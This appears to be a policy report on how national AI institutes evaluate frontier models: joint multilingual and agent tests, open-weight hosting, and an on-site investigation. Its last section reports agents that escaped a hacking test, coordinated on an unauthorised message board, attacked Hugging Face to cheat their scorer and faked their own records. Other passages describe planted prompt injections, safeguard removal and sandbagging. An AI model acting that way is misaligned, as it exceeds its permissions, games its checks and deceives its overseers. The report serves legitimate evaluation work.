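The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the country's AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the companies involved, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

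One of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments covers evaluation in different languages. According to *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (IANS, 2026), companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures. The commitment is voluntary, and companies can choose their own tools and methods.

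This gives an institute a reason to approach a developer, but little to hold the developer to. The commitment is at least as much about usefulness as safety. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as making models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. A company could reasonably say it had kept its promise if it checked that its model answers Telugu questions about farming correctly, but not whether the model refuses Telugu requests for help with a crime.

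Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitment as the first of its kind but worry that it will become a box-ticking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and companies that publish their internal test results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

An institute could make the commitment more concrete by proposing a project. For instance, it could write 300 prompts with local experts and keep half private so they don't end up in training data. The developer would run the public half before each major release and publish the scores by language. The institute would run the private half through the public API and check whether the two sets of scores were similar.

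### Whether small institutes add most here

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, argues that no single organisation can cover every language and culture. In late 2024, IMDA organised a contest in which people looked for stereotypes in models' answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries found over 1,000 examples. The Forum calls institutes "natural partners" for developing tests in local languages. The Forum represents developers, who would presumably be glad to have governments share the work, but its reasoning seems sound.

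The work also suits a small budget. Running 699 prompts on two models produces 1,398 answers, which a few annotators can read within weeks. Kenya, which had no established institute, contributed the Kiswahili analysis. Australia took part more than a year before its institute opened, drawing on researchers at Data61, the Gradient Institute and elsewhere, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Neither country needed a developer's permission. They could also have sent the same prompts to a closed model already on sale without asking permission, provided the developer's terms of use allowed such testing.

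An institute's independence and its knowledge of local law, public services and common crimes are probably stronger advantages than its access to native speakers. Canada found people at home who could analyse Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, but a company in California could do the same. The company has less reason to, especially for a language whose speakers bring in little revenue, and it would be checking its own product.

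An institute can find a safety gap between languages by testing outputs, but often needs more than that to explain it. A harmful answer in Malay might mean the model failed to refuse, the product's filters missed the answer, or both. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear which is responsible for the weaker safety outside English, and recommends testing the model and the product separately. To do this with a closed model, the institute would have to ask the developer to switch off the filters.

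The more serious objection is that a language gap reveals a weak safeguard but little about the limits of what a model can do. If a model refuses a question about pathogens in English and answers it in Kiswahili, the developer has a safeguard to fix, but the institute still doesn't know whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon.

To find that out, it would need a biologist who reads Kiswahili, and a measure of how much the same person could have learned from ordinary web searches in Kiswahili. The Frontier Model Forum also says that tests for biological, chemical and serious cyber risks should measure how much a model helps its user, and not just whether the model follows its policy. People with both the scientific and the language expertise are scarce, and every extra translator who handles such material could leak it. None of the five categories in the joint exercise covered biological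 or chemical weapons.

Language can sometimes affect a model's capabilities. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, so English tests might understate what a model can do. For the cyber part of the joint exercise, Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks so that the institutes could check whether Mistral Large did better or worse outside English, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published no scores in its summary.

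Small institutes, then, seem able to find safeguard failures that developers have missed or not looked for, without special access. To measure the most help a closed model could give a terrorist, they would still need a helpful-only version from the developer.

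## Shared testing of AI agents by the international network

The language tests were the second of the Network's joint exercises. In the third, members tested agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools such as an email account or a command line. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the evaluator has to build working tools and judge a long series of actions instead of a single answer.

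### The Network's history

The American government launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024 and was its first chair. NIST's 2024 fact sheet lists ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The same ten still belong to it. India now has its own institute but is not a member.

By the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a trial exercise on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and how often it made up facts when answering from a supplied text. They learned that small differences in how institutes ran a test could change the results.

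In December 2025 the Network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The United States is still a member but was not one of the nine participants in the agent exercise, although the cyber tests used software that the American institute had written.

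### How the agent exercise worked

The Network published the first results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full account, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026. They identify the models only by letters because the institutes wanted to study the tests rather than rank the models.

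| | Leakage of sensitive information, and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Britain |
| Ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia |
| Helped with analysis | The other institutes, each covering one to three languages | Canada, Kenya and South Korea |
| Models tested | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open-weight) | E and F (both open-weight) |
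| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from the Cybench test set, 79 from InterCode |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |

The nine languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Most of the leakage and fraud tasks came from public test sets. Where a task was a request to a chatbot for instructions, the institutes rewrote it so that the agent had to carry out the action itself. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with India's Airtel Money.

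In some tasks the user asked for something plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send someone's money or private data to a third party. The remaining tasks tested carelessness. For example, a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one contained a password.

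All the tools were simulations of real software, so no agent could send real money or email. Translating the tools was harder than translating the prompts. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, the tool stopped working.

### Leakage and fraud

Model A passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, with rates from about 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 percent. These rates are much lower than the scores in the language exercise, though that exercise used different models and tasks.

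A low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request, or tried to carry one out but couldn't use the tools. Agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English.

The overall rate can also hide opposite weaknesses. In Hindi, Model A passed 61 percent of the tasks with planted instructions but only 41 percent of the criminal requests. Model B passed 11 percent of the tasks with planted instructions and 31 percent of the criminal requests. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should worry most about planted instructions, and it couldn't learn how badly Model B handles them from the overall scores of 48 and 26 percent. The French team concluded that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

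Canada's Farsi analysts often saw an agent complete a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because the tools failed. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The garbled Telugu answers in the language exercise were a similar case.

Agents noticed that the test was a simulation at least seven times in the 312 English runs. The true number could be higher, because the count covers only agents that mentioned it. One agent invented an identity and applied for a US social security number, then remarked that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Unrealistic tools probably helped agents notice. For instance, a fake GitHub search tool didn't accept the syntax that works on the real site.

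Two other models acted as judges and were less accurate than people. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge's output described the agent beginning the harmful task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

Disagreement was lower in the earlier language exercise. This time, the institutes followed the Japanese team's suggestion and kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. Disagreement may have increased partly because this left annotators freer to disagree, but judging a long series of actions is also harder.

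### What the cyber tests taught about method

Both cyber test sets consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent must break into or decode something to find a hidden string of text. Grading is easy because the agent either finds the string or doesn't. Model E succeeded in about 68 percent of its attempts on InterCode and 11 percent on Cybench, which is much harder. Model F's rates were 57 and 8 percent. Newer models outperform both models, so the scores matter less now than what the institutes learned by changing one part of the set-up at a time.

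Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands on InterCode, but its score fell by 39 percent. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited it to the most likely tokens. The key findings at the end of the report list a decline for Model F, which contradicts the detailed results. Seah and colleagues recommend trying settings on a few tasks for each model before the full test. An institute can do this with a closed model only if the developer lets it control the sampling, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access.

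Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. Doubling this limit barely improved Model E's score on Cybench, even though the model had reached the limit in 81 percent of its failed attempts.

The institutes also used the finished runs to estimate scores under smaller token budgets, by counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the smaller limit. On both test sets, scores had mostly stopped improving by one million tokens. Model E wasted tokens, repeating a step of its reasoning almost word for word in 55 percent of its attempts. This result may not apply to stronger models.

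The institutes removed either the tool for running Python programs or the tools for typing commands. The agents usually worked around this, for example by starting Python from the command line. Success rates fell only slightly, but without the Python tool, token use on InterCode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tighter token budget, their scores might have fallen much more.

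**Number of attempts.** Uncertainty about the success rate fell during the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. One attempt would clearly have been too few, since Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others.

An average success rate can also understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7^10). The institutes suggested that future exercises also report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds.

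Reading the transcripts of the runs revealed faults in the tests. One InterCode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten times, and the transcripts showed an agent unable to download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. If all those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, Model E's InterCode score would rise from 68 to about 72 percent and Model F's from 57 to about 74 percent, reversing their order. This assumption is extreme because the search was crude and a better agent could have solved some of the affected tasks anyway. Still, the possible reversal makes it risky to rank the two models without reading the transcripts.

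UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists practices that the Network's members agreed on. The members recommended quality checks such as transcript analysis even for evaluators with little money. In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that a program or a model can grade, and leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps its user. Agents will get particular attention in the next round of guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

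### What pooling achieves

The leakage and fraud tests produced about 2,800 runs in nine languages, and few institutes could have found enough people to read them all. Singapore ran the tests for everyone, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its verdicts on the English runs. In the cyber tests, three institutes first ran the same basic test to make sure their set-ups matched.

Members also contributed their own tools, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Australia again relied on outside researchers, this time including some from Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

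Institutes that share a test set also share its faults. If five institutes use a task that gives the wrong file name, all five will underestimate the model, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. Testing the same ability with different tasks takes more work but provides better evidence.

Pooling their work does much less to help institutes get access to models. Model A was the only closed model among the agents in the main tests, and nothing in the published account suggests that its developer gave the institutes a special version. The exercise therefore didn't show whether members could work together on a model that a developer had shared in confidence.

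Membership in the Network doesn't entitle one institute to another's access to models. If British staff test an unreleased Claude model without its safeguards, Kenyan staff can learn how the test works, but they can't run it on that model. The members also depend on the same few developers. During the September dispute over early access, membership gave Britain no other way to get the models, even though Britain was coordinating the Network.

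### Sharing unpublished results

The Network doesn't appear to have published any binding rule on sharing confidential results. In February its members still described what to share as an open question.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July proposal from Canada's institute, recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. An evaluator that found a way round a model's safeguards could securely send the method to the developer or to Network members, while the public would get only a general description. Evaluators would also withhold a large part of their test sets so that developers couldn't train models on that part.

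*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

Neither proposal overrides a promise of confidentiality to a developer. Britain can share its test tasks with Japan at any time, and Japan can run them once the model is on sale. But Britain would probably need the developer's consent to share results from before the release. It could ask for consent in advance by naming the partner institutes in its agreement with the developer. A developer might agree more readily to sharing a short summary of the findings than full transcripts.

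### Agreements between a few countries

Some members have made closer arrangements with each other. Britain and Australia have signed a memorandum, whose public version is the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The two countries "aim to" share information on AI capabilities, risks and good testing practice, do joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support the Network. The overview doesn't mention joint tests of particular models.

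Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after The Telegraph reported that Britain's early access was back. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards and regularly exchange information about frontier models and how to test them. They have agreed to explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations, but have not yet committed to either.

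They will also improve how they share information, using Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting" where appropriate. Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Its channels already carry secrets, so they could presumably carry confidential test results, but most of the Network's members don't belong to Five Eyes.

The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, includes companies as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms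 sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

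The promise on access is weak. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where it is proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives Japan no early access today could keep that promise and still give it none. The signatories also "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents promptly and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. This wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to report the Medicare breach any sooner.

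The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments or how well they can work without the two leading AI powers. The common format may be the most useful part for a small institute, because two published evaluations often can't be compared when each omits different settings.

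| Arrangement | Testing together | Confidential results | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, since November 2024 | Joint exercises, mostly on open-weight models | No published rule | None |
| Britain–Australia, May 2026 | Joint research on testing methods | Information-sharing, without published details | Not mentioned |
| Britain–Canada, October 2026 | To be explored | Five Eyes channels where appropriate | Not mentioned |
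| Paris Call, November 2026 | A common framework and public repository | Only non-sensitive findings are to be published | Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |

### Asking for access together

The institutes could try to negotiate with developers as a group, though none of these arrangements commits them to do so. They might ask for one evaluation by a joint team, which would share its findings with every member.

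Joint testing would save developers work. If ten institutes each wanted four weeks of testing and the full-time help of one engineer, a developer would have to provide 40 engineer-weeks for every major model. A joint team would need only a few engineer-weeks. The developer would also have to vet only one group of testers. Countries such as Kenya, which have little chance of getting early access on their own, would receive evidence about unreleased models.

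A group could also have more bargaining power if its governments were willing to restrict sales. In the earlier example of a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, one small country could threaten only €200 million in annual sales, whereas several countries that together accounted for 12 percent of turnover could threaten €2.4 billion. But this threat isn't very credible, because it depends on several parliaments passing laws like the EU's.

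Britain might not want to join because it already gets more access than the others, and a developer negotiating with ten governments might offer all of them less than it now offers Britain.

Confidentiality would be difficult as well. Each extra government means more people who could leak a model's weaknesses, and disclosure laws differ between countries. Australia has already released redacted papers, under freedom-of-information law, about its negotiations with Anthropic. A joint team's mistake could also mislead every government involved, whereas separate teams might catch each other's errors.

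Joint bargaining would not prevent the US government from blocking access to a model either. The United States belongs to the Network and could object as a member. A group without the United States would avoid that, but the US government could still order the developer to withhold the model.

A less ambitious version seems more workable. Each institute would keep its own agreements with developers but ask for the same minimum terms, including permission to share a summary of the results with named partners. Britain and Canada could try this first with Cohere, a Canadian developer that has signed the Paris Call and, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, already has a memorandum with Canada's institute. If Cohere agreed, the two institutes could jointly test one of its unreleased models and check whether their arrangements for sharing confidential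 results work before asking an American company to rely on them.

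## Open-weight models, which any institute can host

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download the weights. By contrast, Britain and Canada would need Cohere's agreement to test one of its unreleased models. Companies and governments run open-weight models on their own machines, which is reason enough to test them. An institute can also use them as stand-ins for closed models it can't get, but this is riskier.

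South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all of them after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). It has published its results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on safety than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Both were well over a year old by then, so the comparison is weak evidence about frontier models.

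### Britain's study of the cyber gap

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then found the closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between release dates.

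At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. With this result, AISI's headline range for the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

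The headline leaves out that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test. The evidence for a narrowing gap also rests on only two models from 2026 and on internal tests from 2025 that outsiders can't check.

AISI lists other limits. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cyber skills. Its practice networks have no defenders. When a model got stuck, the step counts didn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks.

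A lag of this kind is also backward-looking. When GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already moved well ahead of the closed models it matched. If no open model caught up with Mythos Preview for a year, the lag would grow to 12 months, but nobody could have predicted that from the July figure. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

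CAISI, the American institute, also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, as AISI did, but on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. Digital Today reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind across five subject areas in another CAISI evaluation. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

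| Open-weight model | What the evaluator measured | Months behind | Evaluator or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 | AISI |
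| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five subject areas | 8 | Digital Today |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 | Barry |

The measured lag also depends on whether we compare best or average performance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July, completed it once in ten attempts in the joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). Measured by first success, the lag was about three months. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, and the most reliable closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. A government worried about patient attackers should probably pay more attention to the first success.

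### What an institute can do with the weights

An institute that has a model's weights can run any test it chooses. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and the way it was hosted limited them to some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, and the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

An institute that hosts an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely. Once a developer updates or retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat an old test on it. With a saved copy of the weights, an institute can rerun a 2026 test in 2028 with better tools and know that any change in the score came from the tools.

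To repeat an evaluation exactly, an institute needs the weights and a record of the software, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* advises keeping such a record. Even then, small rounding differences between computer set-ups can occasionally change a token and alter the rest of a long run. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing software exploits, was 21.4 percent in CAISI's evaluation and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. The published accounts don't explain the difference, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try both set-ups and look for the cause.

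An institute can use open-weight models to check its own equipment. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented cloud servers. Before trusting its results, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on two public science and mathematics tests. A mismatch would have suggested a fault in the installation. A new institute could do the same check before a developer gives it two weeks with an unreleased model, so that it doesn't spend the first week fixing broken software.

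CAISI warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards, since a company can add filters that aren't in the weights. A test of the downloaded model therefore shows only what someone running it privately would get.

An institute can fine-tune an open-weight model to make its own helpful-only version instead of asking a developer for one, and can find out how easily a criminal could do the same. Researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026). In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Any safety claim about an open-weight model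 has to cover these altered versions, since nobody can recall the weights.

Staff can also read and change the activations, for example to find and suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. They can practise on models with known faults. An institute might train one copy of a model to sandbag and test whether colleagues can work out which copy it is. AISI used a similar exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

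Hosting a model also lets an institute keep its test questions secret from the developer. The institute can run the whole experiment on a network with no internet connection, whereas testing through an API requires at least one outside connection.

### Memory

The weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. A common server has eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total, so the model fits with 128 GB left for the text it is processing. At two bytes per parameter, it would need 2,000 GB and a second server.

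GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to the cloud company Vultr. It uses only about 39 billion of them for each token, which saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. At one byte each, the weights take up about 750 GB, so they fit on one H200 server. The two-byte version takes up about 1,500 GB, which is too much for one server, according to *GLM 5.3*, SGLang's guide to running the model. The guide recommends the one-byte version. CAISI used one-byte weights for GLM-5.2, partly because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to customers.

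Kimi K3 is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with each weight stored at four bits, or half a byte. That suggests 1,400 GB, but Hyperstack, another cloud company, measured the files at 1,561 GB. Formats like this also store scaling factors, and models often keep some parts at higher precision, so an institute should check the file size before renting hardware. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory in total, about 25 GB too little, as Spheron notes. Two H200 servers are enough, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives a recipe for this setup.

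These figures are for running a model. Ordinary full fine-tuning needs more memory, roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores gradients and running averages. GLM-5.3 would need about 12,000 GB, or eleven H200 servers. Most evaluators would instead train a small set of added weights, which takes far less memory.

An institute could rent GPUs, as CAISI did, or use a public supercomputer instead of buying its own hardware. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run a trillion-parameter model on a single server in a Bulgarian cluster.

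### The cost of a test campaign

Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 GPUs for $64 an hour in July 2026. Renting them continuously for four weeks would cost about $43,000, excluding staff. That is roughly 1 percent of the Australian institute's yearly budget.

The computing itself could cost much less. Repeating AISI's programme on one model would take at most 875 million tokens for the narrow tasks (70 × 5 × 2.5 million) and 1 billion for the ten runs on The Last Ones. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens on newer GPUs, or about $190 in total. But that price assumes the machine is kept busy with many requests at once. An institute will spend much of its rental time installing software, fixing tasks and reading transcripts, so its bill would probably be thousands of dollars.

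Paying for API access would often be cheaper than hosting a model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised price, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. If the narrow tasks cost the same per token, the whole programme would cost about $860 with GLM-5.2 and $1,600 with Opus. An institute should therefore host a model for the control it gives rather than to save money.

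### From open models to closed ones

The lag is most useful for forecasting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route planted by its builders. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027. An eight-month lag would mean May. A government could reasonably tell hospitals and power companies to be ready by January, even though the jump to Astra may take longer to copy than earlier jumps did.

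Models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so its results should be read with some caution. CAISI has no such interest, and its results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. It did refuse most openly malicious requests, so even for one model the result depends on how the user asks.

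Equal scores can also hide different abilities. CAISI combines many tests into a single number by assuming that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

The method assumes that two models with the same *θ* have the same chance of succeeding at any given task, but real models don't always fit this assumption. GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber score but did significantly worse on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. An institute that used GLM-5.2 as a general substitute for Opus 4.6 would have underestimated Opus's software engineering ability.

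Hidden behaviours are even harder to infer, because they depend on how a developer trained a particular model. A backdoor in a closed model won't show up in an open model that never saw the same training data. Even two models from one company can differ sharply. OpenAI's monitor caught Sol's deliberately wrong answers far more often than Astra's, and GLM-5.3 is unlikely to be a better guide to Astra than Sol was.

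Findings about a model's internals don't carry over directly to closed models either. Each of Kimi K3's 93 layers represents a token with 7,168 numbers, called activations, and a simple probe trained on one layer has one weight for each number. A closed model may use a different number of activations, and even if the count matched, they would mean something else. The institute can reuse its training method, but it would need the closed model's activations to build a new probe.

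Even comparing scores depends partly on developers. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, which customers can't do. An institute in Nairobi could rerun ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 to check CAISI's score of 21.4 percent, but it would have to trust the 57.2 percent reported for Mythos Preview.

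## Inspection at the developer's offices, secure interfaces and the transfer of weights

An evaluator who wants more than a developer's published scores can ask to work at the developer's offices. Three researchers did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the company's agents had escaped from a hacking test and attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another American AI safety group.

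### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* lists the seven questions that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself contributed.

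The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and how good the company's own investigation was. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. A government deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents would probably want those answers most.

The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days. The researchers took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, plus 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The researchers couldn't extract data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

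They established that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its cyber filters.

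The agents were taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes researchers found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

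The researchers' first set of about 285 transcripts was much less useful. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion, so they couldn't show how many agents found the message board but stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. From these, the researchers could report that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack had joined in.

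They also checked whether their set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Even if they had matched all 100, as much as 3 percent of the messages could still have come from agents they had no transcript for, since a sample of 100 would miss all such messages about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the check was more likely to reveal a careless omission than a deliberate one. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate omission.

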